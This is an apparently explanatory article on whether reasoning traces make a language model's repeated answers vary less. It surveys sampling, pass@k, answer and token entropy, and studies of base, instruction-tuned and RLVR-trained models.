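# Whether reasoning before answering makes a model's answers vary less, and how to read repeated samples in evaluations

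## What does it mean for a model's answers to vary?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine draws one at random. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and it is not obvious in advance how this affects the variation. It could reduce it by catching mistakes, or increase it because the model reasons differently on each run.

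Studies of whether reasoning makes a model's answers vary less are hard to compare because they use "variance" to mean several different quantities. A change in training or prompting can raise one of these quantities while lowering another.

### Sampling and temperature

For a question x, the probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities: P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) and so on. An early draw therefore changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. Two common settings control how random the draws are.

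The sampling routine applies a temperature T by raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these stay the same at T = 1 and become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the first token's probability approaches 1. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, that set is the first two tokens in this example.

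The answer distribution is the probability of each final answer when one model answers the same question repeatedly under fixed settings. It depends on both the model and the settings. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much the settings matter on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5% when the settings changed from a temperature of T = 0.6 and a cut-off of p = 0.9 to T = 1 with no cut-off. The accuracy of the instruction-trained version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. So part of the difference between two models compared at the same temperature may come from how each responds to that temperature.

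### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Developers train these models in stages. A base model, such as Llama-3-70B, has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model, such as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, has had further training to follow requests and answer in the way people prefer. A reasoning model has been trained to write a long reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before its final answer.

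The two main ways to train a reasoning model are reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and distillation. In RLVR, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training makes the sampled texts that earned a 1 more likely and the others less likely. The reward does not depend on the reasoning trace, so a wrong argument that happens to end on the right number earns the full reward. In distillation, a smaller model trains on traces that a stronger reasoning model wrote. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which appear in many of the experiments on answer spread, were trained this way.

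A reasoning model's output has two parts, and it helps to keep them apart in the notation. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write z for the trace and a for the answer that follows it, with a special marker in the text showing where one stops and the other starts. The model gives trace z the probability π(z | x), and after that trace it gives answer a the probability π(a | x, z). The chance of seeing answer a on a fresh run is then a sum over every trace the model might have written:

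m(a | x) = Σ π(z | x) π(a | x, z)

This m is the answer distribution. A single run does not reveal it, since a single run contains one trace.

### Majority vote and pass@k

Two summaries of repeated samples turn up throughout the literature, and they reward different things.

Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, takes the most frequent answer among several samples as the model's answer. Arzhantsev and colleagues explain, in terms of m, that this works because the vote estimates which answer has the most total support across all traces, even if no single trace is very likely. Majority vote needs answers that are easy to match. An exact-match vote would treat two programs as different answers if they implemented the same algorithm with different variable names. The same problem affects any measure of answer spread, because "0.5" and "1/2" count as different answers unless they are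 standardised.

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is marked correct, averaged over questions. The obvious way to measure it is to draw k samples per question and count the questions with a success, but this gives a noisy result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed drawing a larger number n, counting the c correct ones, and computing for each question

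pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of possible k-sample subsets that contain no correct answer. Suppose a model answers a question four times and is right once, and we want pass@2. There are C(4, 2) = 6 pairs of samples, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them miss the correct one, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@2 directly from the observed accuracy, here as 1 − (1 − 0.25)² = 0.44, is biased and gives too low a result on average. For example, with two samples on a question whose true accuracy is 0.5, this estimate averages 0.625, while the true pass@2 is 0.75. The formula above averages exactly 0.75.

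A model can solve many more problems when it gets many samples per problem instead of one. Codex, the OpenAI model for which Chen and colleagues devised the estimator, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. One of their example problems had a single-sample success rate of 0.5%, which gives about a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred samples.

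However, a correct sample is useful only if someone can identify it. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle who has seen the tests pick the best of k samples. With 100 samples per problem, a further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of problems when the oracle picked, but 44.5% when the sample with the model's highest average log-probability per token was used. Pass@k also rewards variety among the samples. For one mid-sized model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

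### Four quantities called variance

*The spread of final answers* is how widely m distributes its probability. The usual measure is answer entropy, −Σ m(a | x) log m(a | x), which is zero when every sample gives the same answer and grows as the samples scatter over more answers. (Entropies here use natural logarithms, so four equally likely answers have an entropy of log 4, about 1.39.) Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, estimate it from 32 samples per question and count all outputs that never reach an answer as a single answer, "NA". *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), which uses 16 samples, notes that the estimate is biased when samples are few. The bias is downwards because rare answers tend to be missed, and 16 samples can never yield an entropy above log 16, about 2.77. Comparisons therefore need the same number of samples on both sides.

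*The spread of correctness* measures how much a model's answers vary between right and wrong, ignoring which wrong answer it gives. Two models can therefore have the same spread of correctness even if one gives a wider range of answers. For example, suppose both answer a question correctly 20% of the time. The first gives the same wrong answer in all its other runs, while the second divides its errors evenly among eight wrong answers.

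| | One recurring wrong answer | Eight wrong answers, 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Variance of correctness | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Answer entropy | 0.50 | 2.16 |
| pass@5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Majority vote over many samples | wrong | right |

These two models have the same accuracy, correctness variance and pass@k, but a majority vote can improve accuracy only for the one with more scattered answers.

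Real models show a pattern similar to the one in the left-hand column. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compares two small Qwen models before and after RLVR, sampling 256 responses per question and grouping them by final answer. Answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions the base model had almost never answered correctly. On the harder questions, the trained models often concentrated on wrong answers.

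*The spread of reasoning paths* is how much the reasoning traces differ between runs. If one run reaches 12 by algebra and another by trial and error, their paths differ even though their answers agree. Researchers usually estimate this spread with token entropy, the average uncertainty over the next token, or with the branching factor, which converts that average into an effective number of plausible next tokens. Wu and colleagues found that path spread and answer spread can move in opposite directions, so token entropy is not a reliable guide to answer diversity. In ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with prolonged RLVR training, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 relative to its starting checkpoint, while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In a larger model, DAPO-32B, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Both measures fell for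 the AceReason and Skywork models in the same comparison.

*The spread of benchmark scores* is the variation in a total over many questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits it into two parts. Prediction variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Data variance comes from questions differing in difficulty, so a different but equally good set of questions would have produced a different score. For right-or-wrong marks, the two always add up to P(1 − P), where P is the average accuracy over all questions and samples.

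Two models can both score 50% on a test of 164 questions, one by always getting the same 82 right and the other by having an even chance on every question. Both have a total variance of 0.25 per question, which gives a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points. The first model's variance is all data variance, which comes from differences between questions, while the second's is all prediction variance, which comes from differences between repeated answers to the same question. If the test is rerun, only the second model's score will change, typically by several points. The balance between the two kinds of variance depends on temperature. Comparing pairs of models on the code-reasoning test CRUXEval, Wang found that data variance dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction variance at 0.8, with about the same total. Error bars and reliability metrics depend on this split. A steady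 benchmark score is weak evidence about individual questions, because fluctuations on hundreds of questions largely cancel out in the average.

### Correctness variance follows from accuracy

Score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let p be the chance of a correct answer to a given question. The average mark is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average squared mark is also p. Variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

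variance of correctness = p − p² = p(1 − p)

A model's correctness variance on a question depends only on its accuracy on that question, so reporting both adds no information.

Some findings about reasoning and "variance" may only reflect a change in accuracy. If reasoning raises accuracy on a hard question from 0.1 to 0.5, correctness variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25, the highest value it can take. If reasoning raises accuracy on an easier question from 0.5 to 0.95, the variance falls to about 0.05. A researcher with a hard benchmark could therefore report that reasoning makes models erratic, while another with an easy benchmark could report that it makes them consistent, even though both are describing an improvement in accuracy.

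Lower variance in correctness may also mean that accuracy fell to zero. A model that is always wrong has a correctness variance of 0, just like one that is always right. Yue and colleagues plotted accuracy question by question for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Minerva, a mathematics and science benchmark. After RLVR, more questions had accuracy near 1 and fewer had accuracies such as 0.1 or 0.2, but more also had accuracy of exactly 0. When accuracy on a question falls from 0.1 to 0, correctness becomes more consistent even though the model does worse.

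The formula applies to one question at a time, so measuring how much correctness varies between runs requires computing p(1 − p) for each question and then averaging. Applying the formula to a benchmark accuracy of 50% gives 0.25, but the model that always gets the same 82 questions right has that accuracy and a variance of zero on every question.

### Certainty within a trace, variation between traces

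Answer entropy has no such fixed relation to accuracy, so it is the better measure of whether reasoning narrows a model's answers. It can also mislead, because there are two places to measure it.

Write A for the answer and Z for the trace, both random. For any particular trace z and answer a,

−log m(a | x) = −log π(a | x, z) + log [π(a | x, z) / m(a | x)]

because the π terms cancel. Now average both sides over the traces and answers that the model actually produces. The left side becomes H(A | x), the answer entropy across fresh runs. The first term on the right becomes H(A | x, Z), the uncertainty about the answer that remains, on average, once a trace is complete. The last term is the mutual information between answer and trace, I(A; Z | x), which measures how much the answer depends on which trace the model happened to write. Hence

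H(A | x) = H(A | x, Z) + I(A; Z | x)

Because mutual information is never negative, the uncertainty at the end of a trace is a lower bound on the spread between runs, and the true spread can be much larger.

Suppose the right answer to a word problem is 12. In half of its traces, a model sets the problem up properly and gets 12. In 30% it misreads a ratio and gets 18, and in the remaining 20% it skips a step and gets 24. Every trace ends in an explicit calculation, so the answer token that follows has probability 1 and H(A | x, Z) is zero. Yet new runs keep producing 12, 18 and 24 in those proportions, so H(A | x) is 1.03 nats, all of which is mutual information between the answer and the trace.

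Suppose the same model, asked to answer at once without a trace, gives those three numbers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its answer entropy is again 1.03. Someone who looked only at token probabilities would conclude that reasoning had removed all the uncertainty, but running the question a hundred times each way would show no difference. Reasoning narrows the answers only if different traces converge on the same result. For example, if 90% of the traces reached 12 and the rest reached 18, answer entropy would drop to 0.33.

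Real models can be highly certain at the answer token. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the more than 15,000 questions of MMLU, asking once for just the letter and once for at least three steps of thinking first. In all seven, the average probability of the chosen option was higher after reasoning, and it rose more when the choice was wrong. Better accuracy cannot explain this, because even on the questions where both prompts led to the same option, the gap between the models' probabilities and their actual accuracy (the expected calibration error) grew in every model, for example from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama-3.1-8B. After reasoning, Fu and colleagues measured π(a | x, z), the probability given a trace. This is good evidence that H(A | x, Z) is small, but no evidence about H(A | x), which requires fresh traces to measure.

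The same caution applies to studies that track answer entropy along a trace. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) describes a test that cuts a trace off at 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, appends a sentence announcing the final answer, and samples eight continuations from each point. Entropy declined along the trace and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong. If the model instead continues normally from each point, a decline is guaranteed on average, because knowing more of the trace cannot increase the expected uncertainty about the final answer. Such a decline shows that a run is settling on an answer, but not whether the next run will settle on the same one.

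*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) treats the dependence of answer on trace as a virtue. It defines the usefulness of a reasoning chain as its mutual information with the correct answer, so a useful chain narrows the possibilities a lot. That definition is sensible when the target is the correct answer, but if the target is the model's own answer, the same kind of quantity is exactly the part of the spread that differs from run to run. In the word problem, the traces completely determine the model's answer, and half of them are wrong.

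*Thought Branches* (2025) concludes that a single trace is not enough to interpret a reasoning model, and resamples from chosen points within the trace to see which other continuations were possible. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks the probabilities of all the candidate answers during a trace, and finds that traces with the same endpoint and similar entropy curves can still reach that endpoint in quite different ways.

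A model's reasoning can also vary without changing its answer. *GRAPHEVAL* (2026) notes that when every trace determines its answer, the entropy of the traces splits into H(Z) = H(A) + H(Z | A), where H(Z | A) measures variation among traces that agree on the answer. This variation doesn't affect a majority vote. If the model in the word problem had ten equally likely ways of reaching each of its three answers, its trace entropy would be 1.03 + 2.30 = 3.33, and more than two thirds of that would have no effect on its final answer.

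### The three comparisons in the evidence

Experiments on whether reasoning narrows answers compare different things, and a result from one kind does not automatically carry over to another.

Some studies compare a base model with a reasoning model. The two have different weights, so any difference in their answers reflects all the training between them as well as the presence of a reasoning trace. The "base" is also not always a true base model. Yue and colleagues start from true base models in mathematics, but their coding comparisons start from an instruction-tuned model and from a distilled model that already writes long traces. ProRL also starts from a distilled reasoning model, so its drop in answer entropy is an effect of additional RLVR on a model that already reasoned before answering.

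Turning reasoning on and off in a single model keeps the weights fixed. This comparison comes closest to the question most people have in mind. Some models have a switch for it, and with others researchers change the prompt, as Fu and colleagues did. They instructed ordinary chat models to think step by step, but a model trained with RLVR might respond differently.

The remaining comparison is between short and long reasoning. Researchers may compare accuracy, entropy or error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's total error that comes from inconsistency between samples. The results are hard to interpret because the model usually determines the trace length, not the experimenter. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* reports that shorter traces were more accurate at every level of difficulty, but a trace may be long because the model had trouble on that run and kept going. Imposing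 a token limit removes this ambiguity but forces the model to answer before some traces are finished.

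## Do reasoning models give less varied answers than base models?

Reasoning models give less varied answers than base models in most measurements. However, instruction-tuned models that answer without a long reasoning trace also vary less than base models, and the best attempt to separate the effects of training and reasoning before answering suggests that training causes most of the reduction.

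### Branching factor

The most detailed comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who estimate how many plausible next tokens a model has at each step. Take outputs of N tokens, and let H(Y | x) be the entropy of the distribution over whole outputs. The branching factor is

B = exp(H(Y | x) / N)

A tree that splits into B branches at each of N steps has B^N ends. The branching factor B is defined so that B^N equals exp(H(Y | x)), the effective number of different outputs. B would be 2 for a model that always chose between two equally likely tokens, and 1 for a model with no uncertainty.

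Nobody can compute H(Y | x) exactly, because it is a sum over every possible output. Yang and colleagues estimate it from 50 sampled outputs per prompt, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. For a short output, they compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at every step and average over the steps. For a long output this takes too much memory, so they use −log P(y | x) divided by the length, which needs only the probabilities of the tokens drawn. At each step, the negative log-probability of the drawn token on average equals that step's entropy. The deviations at different steps are uncorrelated, so they largely cancel over a long output. They then average the estimates from the 50 outputs and take the exponential to get the prompt's branching factor.

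Base models in the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families had branching factors roughly two to five times as high as those of their instruction-tuned versions, on tasks that included exam questions, news articles and stories. The gap was widest at the start of the output, where the branching factor could be about 12 for a base model and 1.2 for the tuned one.

In both kinds of model, the branching factor also tended to fall as an output got longer. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally declined again. Models seem to become more predictable as they condition on more of their own text, whatever the task, while training determines how predictable they are at the start.

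This complicates comparisons with reasoning models, whose longer outputs have more of their tokens in the predictable part. Yang and colleagues therefore cut outputs to the same length before comparing them. On MMLU, the R1-distilled Llama models had lower branching factors than the Llama-3 Instruct models at every length, including the shortest. Length alone therefore does not explain the difference, but this comparison did not include base models.

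Yang and colleagues also restarted the R1-distilled 8B model partway through its MMLU outputs, keeping the text up to the 25th or the 200th token and sampling a new continuation. Accuracy dropped substantially at both points. They conclude that the model had committed itself to a path, and that anyone who wants varied samples should branch early. But the drop is weak evidence of commitment. When the same model writes an opening and then samples a new continuation, the result has the same distribution as an ordinary output, so average accuracy should not change. Something else must have differed, such as the sampling settings or the choice of openings.

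### Steadier marks on MMLU-STEM

The same paper measures how much correctness varies when models repeatedly answer 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU at a temperature of 0.6. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points for single samples and for majority votes over 3, 8 and 16 samples. The accuracies come from a separate table in the paper that omits the distilled 70B model.

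| Model | Accuracy | 1 sample | Vote of 3 | Vote of 8 | Vote of 16 | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 27.8 | 19.5 | 13.2 | 9.2 | 1.31 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 1.28 |
| R1-distilled Llama-70B | – | 14.3 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 36.4 | 29.8 | 20.4 | 14.1 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 31.5 | 24.6 | 17.3 | 12.9 | 1.31 |
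| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 66.3% | 27.1 | 20.9 | 13.9 | 9.1 | 1.23 |

These figures must describe typical single questions, because if a model answered 200 questions independently, its total score would have a standard deviation of at most about 3.5 points.

Average accuracy explains almost none of the decline in standard deviation from 27.8 points for the 70B base model to 16.4 for the Instruct model. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its correctness on that question has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). If every question were equally hard for a model, the base model's accuracy of 78.0% would give a standard deviation of 41.4 points, and the Instruct model's 78.5% would give 41.1. The Instruct model must therefore be close to always right on more questions and close to always wrong on more, with fewer in between.

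The same calculation for the 8B models gives 49.8 points for the base model, 48.3 for Instruct and 47.3 for the distilled model. If the measured values had fallen in proportion from the base model's 36.4, they would have been 35.3 for Instruct and 34.5 for the distilled model, but they were 31.5 and 27.1. By this rough estimate, higher accuracy explains about a fifth of the drop from the base model to the distilled one.

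The gap between the 70B Instruct and distilled models (16.4 versus 14.3) is harder to interpret, because an accuracy of about 85% in the distilled model would explain all of it. So at this size there is good evidence that instruction tuning made correctness steadier, but no good evidence that training on reasoning traces added anything beyond better accuracy.

Yang and colleagues call the branching factor a strong predictor of these standard deviations. It puts the three models of each size in the right order, but both distilled models have a branching factor of 1.23, and the smaller one's marks vary almost twice as much as the larger one's.

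### Narrow steps can still make many paths

A lower branching factor need not mean fewer possible reasoning traces, because the total entropy of an output is N log B and reasoning models write more tokens. Suppose the 70B base model writes 200 tokens with a branching factor of 1.31, and the distilled model writes 2,000 tokens with a branching factor of 1.23. (These lengths are illustrative, not measured.) The total entropies are

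200 × log 1.31 ≈ 54 nats

2,000 × log 1.23 ≈ 414 nats

The distilled model has fewer choices at each step but far more possible outputs. With these branching factors, its total entropy is higher than the base model's once it writes more than about 261 tokens. Its answers can still vary less than the base model's if most of its reasoning traces end in the same answer.

The branching factor also doesn't measure how much a choice changes the text that follows. Yang and colleagues give the example of a step with two equally likely near-synonyms, after which the text continues in nearly the same way. The branching factor is 2, but the samples are alike. If another step gives one token a 99% probability and another token 1%, the branching factor is close to 1, even if the rare token sends the text in a completely different direction.

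A trained model can be more certain about each token on problems where its final answers vary more. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports both token entropy and answer entropy for a model trained with GSPO, a form of RLVR. On AMC 2023, a set of school competition problems, average token entropy was 0.087 and answer entropy was 1.64. On the harder AIME 2025, token entropy was lower, at 0.065, but answer entropy was higher, at 4.88.

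### Narrowing without a reasoning trace

If instruction tuning makes a model's answers vary less, the effect should show up even when the model only names a multiple-choice option. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* by asking models each question ten times. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU with four options per question. An answer counted as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. The table gives the share of questions with a consistent answer for two base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

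| Model | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Granite-3.1-8B (base) | 63% | 28% | 11% |
| Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78% | 57% | 44% |

The instruction-tuned models were more consistent at every temperature, and the gap was larger at higher temperatures. Higher accuracy again explains only part of the increase in consistency. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.5% with instruction tuning, while its share of consistent answers rose by 26 points. The share of questions it got consistently wrong also rose, from 10% to 22%.

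Larger models were even more consistent. Three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters answered 96% to 99% of the questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3, and at least 87% at a temperature of 1.

Pinhanez and colleagues also compared four medical models with the models from which their developers had fine-tuned them, using MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with five options. They call all four starting models "base", but two were already instruction-tuned. Separating them changes the picture. These are the shares of consistent answers at a temperature of 0.3:

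| Starting model | Before medical fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 72% | 96% |
| Llama-1-7B (base) | 20% | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 79% | 75% |

Fine-tuning made the true base models much more consistent but did little to make the others more consistent. At a temperature of 0.7, it made both instruction-tuned models less consistent. One fell from 70% to 60%, and the other from 58% to 34%. Further training does not always make a model's answers less varied, and the effect seems to depend a lot on which model is being trained.

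The Llama models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and the reasoning models that Yang and colleagues tested were trained by distillation, not RLVR. Newer models show similar narrowing on some tasks. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) computes the exact probability that models give each number when asked to pick one of 30. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy in every pair of base and instruction-tuned models. Greater accuracy cannot explain the change, because the task has no right answer. The base version of Qwen3-4B gave its most likely number, 15, a probability of 0.07, while the chat version gave 17 a probability of 0.92. Entropy was 3.26 for the base version and about 0.32 for the chat version, out of a maximum of 3.40.

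The result does not hold for every model and measure. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) scores how well repeated samples match a distribution that the prompt describes. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-2B scored slightly better than its base model on three of four measures, perhaps because it interpreted the request more accurately.

Current models also differ widely from one another. In *CogGym* (2026), which gives people and models the same psychology experiments, repeated answers from GPT-5.2 without thinking had 72% of the variability found among people. The figure was 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus. The comparison included no base models, but such large differences make it risky to generalise from two or three model families.

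Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Know Thy Reasoner* from newer base, instruction-tuned and RLVR-trained models, including Olmo 3 and Qwen3. They gave each model 16 attempts at each of 1,024 hard mathematics problems. In one condition all the attempts were independent, and in others the model spent most of them refining six promising openings. Refinement mostly helped or made no difference to the instruction-tuned and RLVR-trained models, but it left the base models' results unchanged or worse. Choraria and colleagues argue that base models spread their attempts over more approaches, so concentrating on a few openings hurts their results more. Alternatively, base models may be worse at criticising and repairing their own work.

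### Is it the training or the thinking?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tried to separate the effect of extra training from that of the reasoning trace. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They studied 13 models with 7 billion parameters each. Besides the base model, these came from three lines of training:

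- **Think** models learned from about 2.3 million examples with reasoning traces, written by two other models. This stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RLVR.
- **Instruct** models went through the same three stages with broader data and no reasoning traces. Their training began from the Think model after SFT, so they are not a fully separate line.
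- **RL-Zero** models went straight from the base model to RLVR.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, coding, summarisation, creative writing and questions about contested values. They removed the reasoning traces and measured how much the remaining text varied in four ways. The first counts distinct word sequences. The second measures the distance between sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. The third uses a classifier to check how much the outputs contradict each other. The fourth, the Vendi score, gives the effective number of dissimilar outputs. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

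| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models ended up with about the same variety, even though only the Think models reason at length before answering. The Vendi score, which measures variety, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 in both lines. In the Think line, nearly all of the loss came from SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of the SFT data, in which only two models wrote all the examples.

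Yang and colleagues also found that SFT could be the main cause. In the 7B version of OLMo-2, an earlier model in this family, SFT lowered the branching factor on story writing by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13B version, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. Yang and colleagues suggest that this training mostly steers a model towards narrow continuations that the base model already contains. When a small instruction-tuned model supplied single words wherever the Llama-3-70B base model was unsure, the base model's branching factor fell quickly.

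Karouzos and colleagues directly tested the effect of thinking by inserting an empty reasoning block into the Think models' outputs, which made them answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and by 32% on harder geometry problems. Removing the reasoning left embedding distance about the same at every training stage. The largest exception was creative writing, where the distance rose by 0.046, which is small compared with the fall from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think model.

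This is good evidence that the training changed the weights in a way that removing the trace does not undo. But embedding distance is a poor measure of whether final answers agree, because "the answer is 12" and "the answer is 18" are very similar sentences. On mathematics, the contradiction score rose without the trace, from 0.70 to 0.87 on GSM8K and from 0.73 to 0.91 on algebra. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that the models gave more varied wrong answers. So the reasoning trace may well have made final answers less varied on these tasks, even though it barely affected the overall variety of the text.

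Some of the decline in variety came from the models making fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 57% to 64% of the decline remained on mathematics, 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a coding test. Another part of the decline may come from how they prepared the outputs. They removed the Think models' traces but kept any working that the base model wrote, so differences in working count towards variety only for the base model.

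The RL-Zero results are weak evidence that RLVR barely reduces variety. These models scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model, and training that changes accuracy so little may not change variety much either. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, RLVR also started from base models, and answer entropy fell.

### How RLVR lowers entropy

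In a common form of RLVR called GRPO, the model samples a group of answers to each question and the checker marks them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually with some rescaling. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. Training then raises the logits, the scores that determine token probabilities, for tokens in answers with positive advantages and lowers them for tokens in answers with negative advantages.

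Whether this raises or lowers entropy depends on which tokens gain. If the score of token v changes by a small amount Δz(v), its probability π(v) changes by about π(v) × (Δz(v) − the average of Δz), where the average is weighted by the probabilities. Putting this into the formula for entropy gives

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π(v), Δz(v))

When the tokens whose scores rise are mostly those that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Raising the first token's score by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.02, while raising the third's by the same amount increases it by about 0.01.

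RLVR usually does the first of these. It can reward only what the model samples, and most successful samples consist of tokens that the model already favoured. A rare token that leads to a correct answer would raise entropy, but it seldom comes up. Cui, Zhang and colleagues, in a summary of their work in verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation of a training library, report that the covariance stayed positive during training and entropy fell steadily. They also fitted a simple relation between performance R and entropy H:

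R = −a exp(H) + b

Here a and b are constants. On this account, performance rises as the model's entropy falls, and the model stops improving when entropy reaches zero and performance reaches its maximum, b − a.

The process also reinforces itself. *STARE* (2026) describes how the samples in a group become more alike as entropy falls. When all of them are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

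The covariance formula has held up well in later tests. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six versions of RLVR. The formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between successive points in training in 42 of 44 cases, and its median error for the size of the change was 12.7%.

Lower entropy does not have to mean fewer ways of reaching the right answer. Let R be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the chance of a correct one. Since the output determines R, Yu and colleagues can split the total entropy exactly:

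H(Y | x) = H(R | x) + p H(Y | R = 1, x) + (1 − p) H(Y | R = 0, x)

The total entropy of a model's outputs combines uncertainty about success, variety among correct outputs and variety among wrong ones. Suppose a model has 100 correct traces and 900 wrong ones, all equally likely. Its total entropy is log 1,000, or 6.91. If training eliminated all the wrong traces and left the others equally likely, the entropy would fall to log 100, or 4.61, even though the model could still produce every correct trace.

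Real training removed some correct approaches too. Yu and colleagues used a judge model to group correct solutions by strategy, then computed the effective number of strategies before and after RLVR. The trained models kept 84% to 99.9% of that number. The loss is modest compared with the gains in accuracy. On the MATH500 benchmark, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 36.0% to between 68.6% and 77.2%. The study used one model family and a single training run for each method, so small differences between the methods may be noise.

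Token entropy was also higher in wrong traces than in correct ones for every trained model. The difference remained clear for 10 of the 12 models when Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong traces for the same questions. High average entropy after training may partly reflect uncertainty on questions the model gets wrong. Average entropy also did not predict accuracy well. The GTPO training method drove token entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the 7B model reached 71.0% on MATH500.

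RLVR seems to preserve much of the base model's pattern of uncertainty. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) tracked the 20% of token positions with the highest entropy as RLVR trained the base version of Qwen3-14B. At the end of training, about 87% of these positions were the same as in the base model. Entropy rose most at positions where it was already high. This could help explain how average token entropy rose in models such as ProRL while their answer entropy fell. A model can have several plausible next tokens at a few positions and still reach the same answer from most of them.

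Developers can slow the loss of entropy by limiting the updates with the highest covariance. Cui and colleagues' method, KL-Cov, kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary GRPO did late in training. It also raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8% to 52.2%. Raising the sampling temperature helps less. According to *STARE*, doing so during training only delays the collapse in entropy. Yue and colleagues raised an RLVR model's temperature after training until its output entropy matched the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts.

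## Does turning reasoning on narrow the answers of a single model?

The effect depends on the task and on whether the model was trained to reason. On factual questions, models trained to think give consistently correct answers to more questions when thinking is on, while Gemma 3 models that are only prompted to reason become less consistent. On questions that divide people, prompted reasoning seems to make some models' repeated answers more varied. In story writing, it makes little difference.

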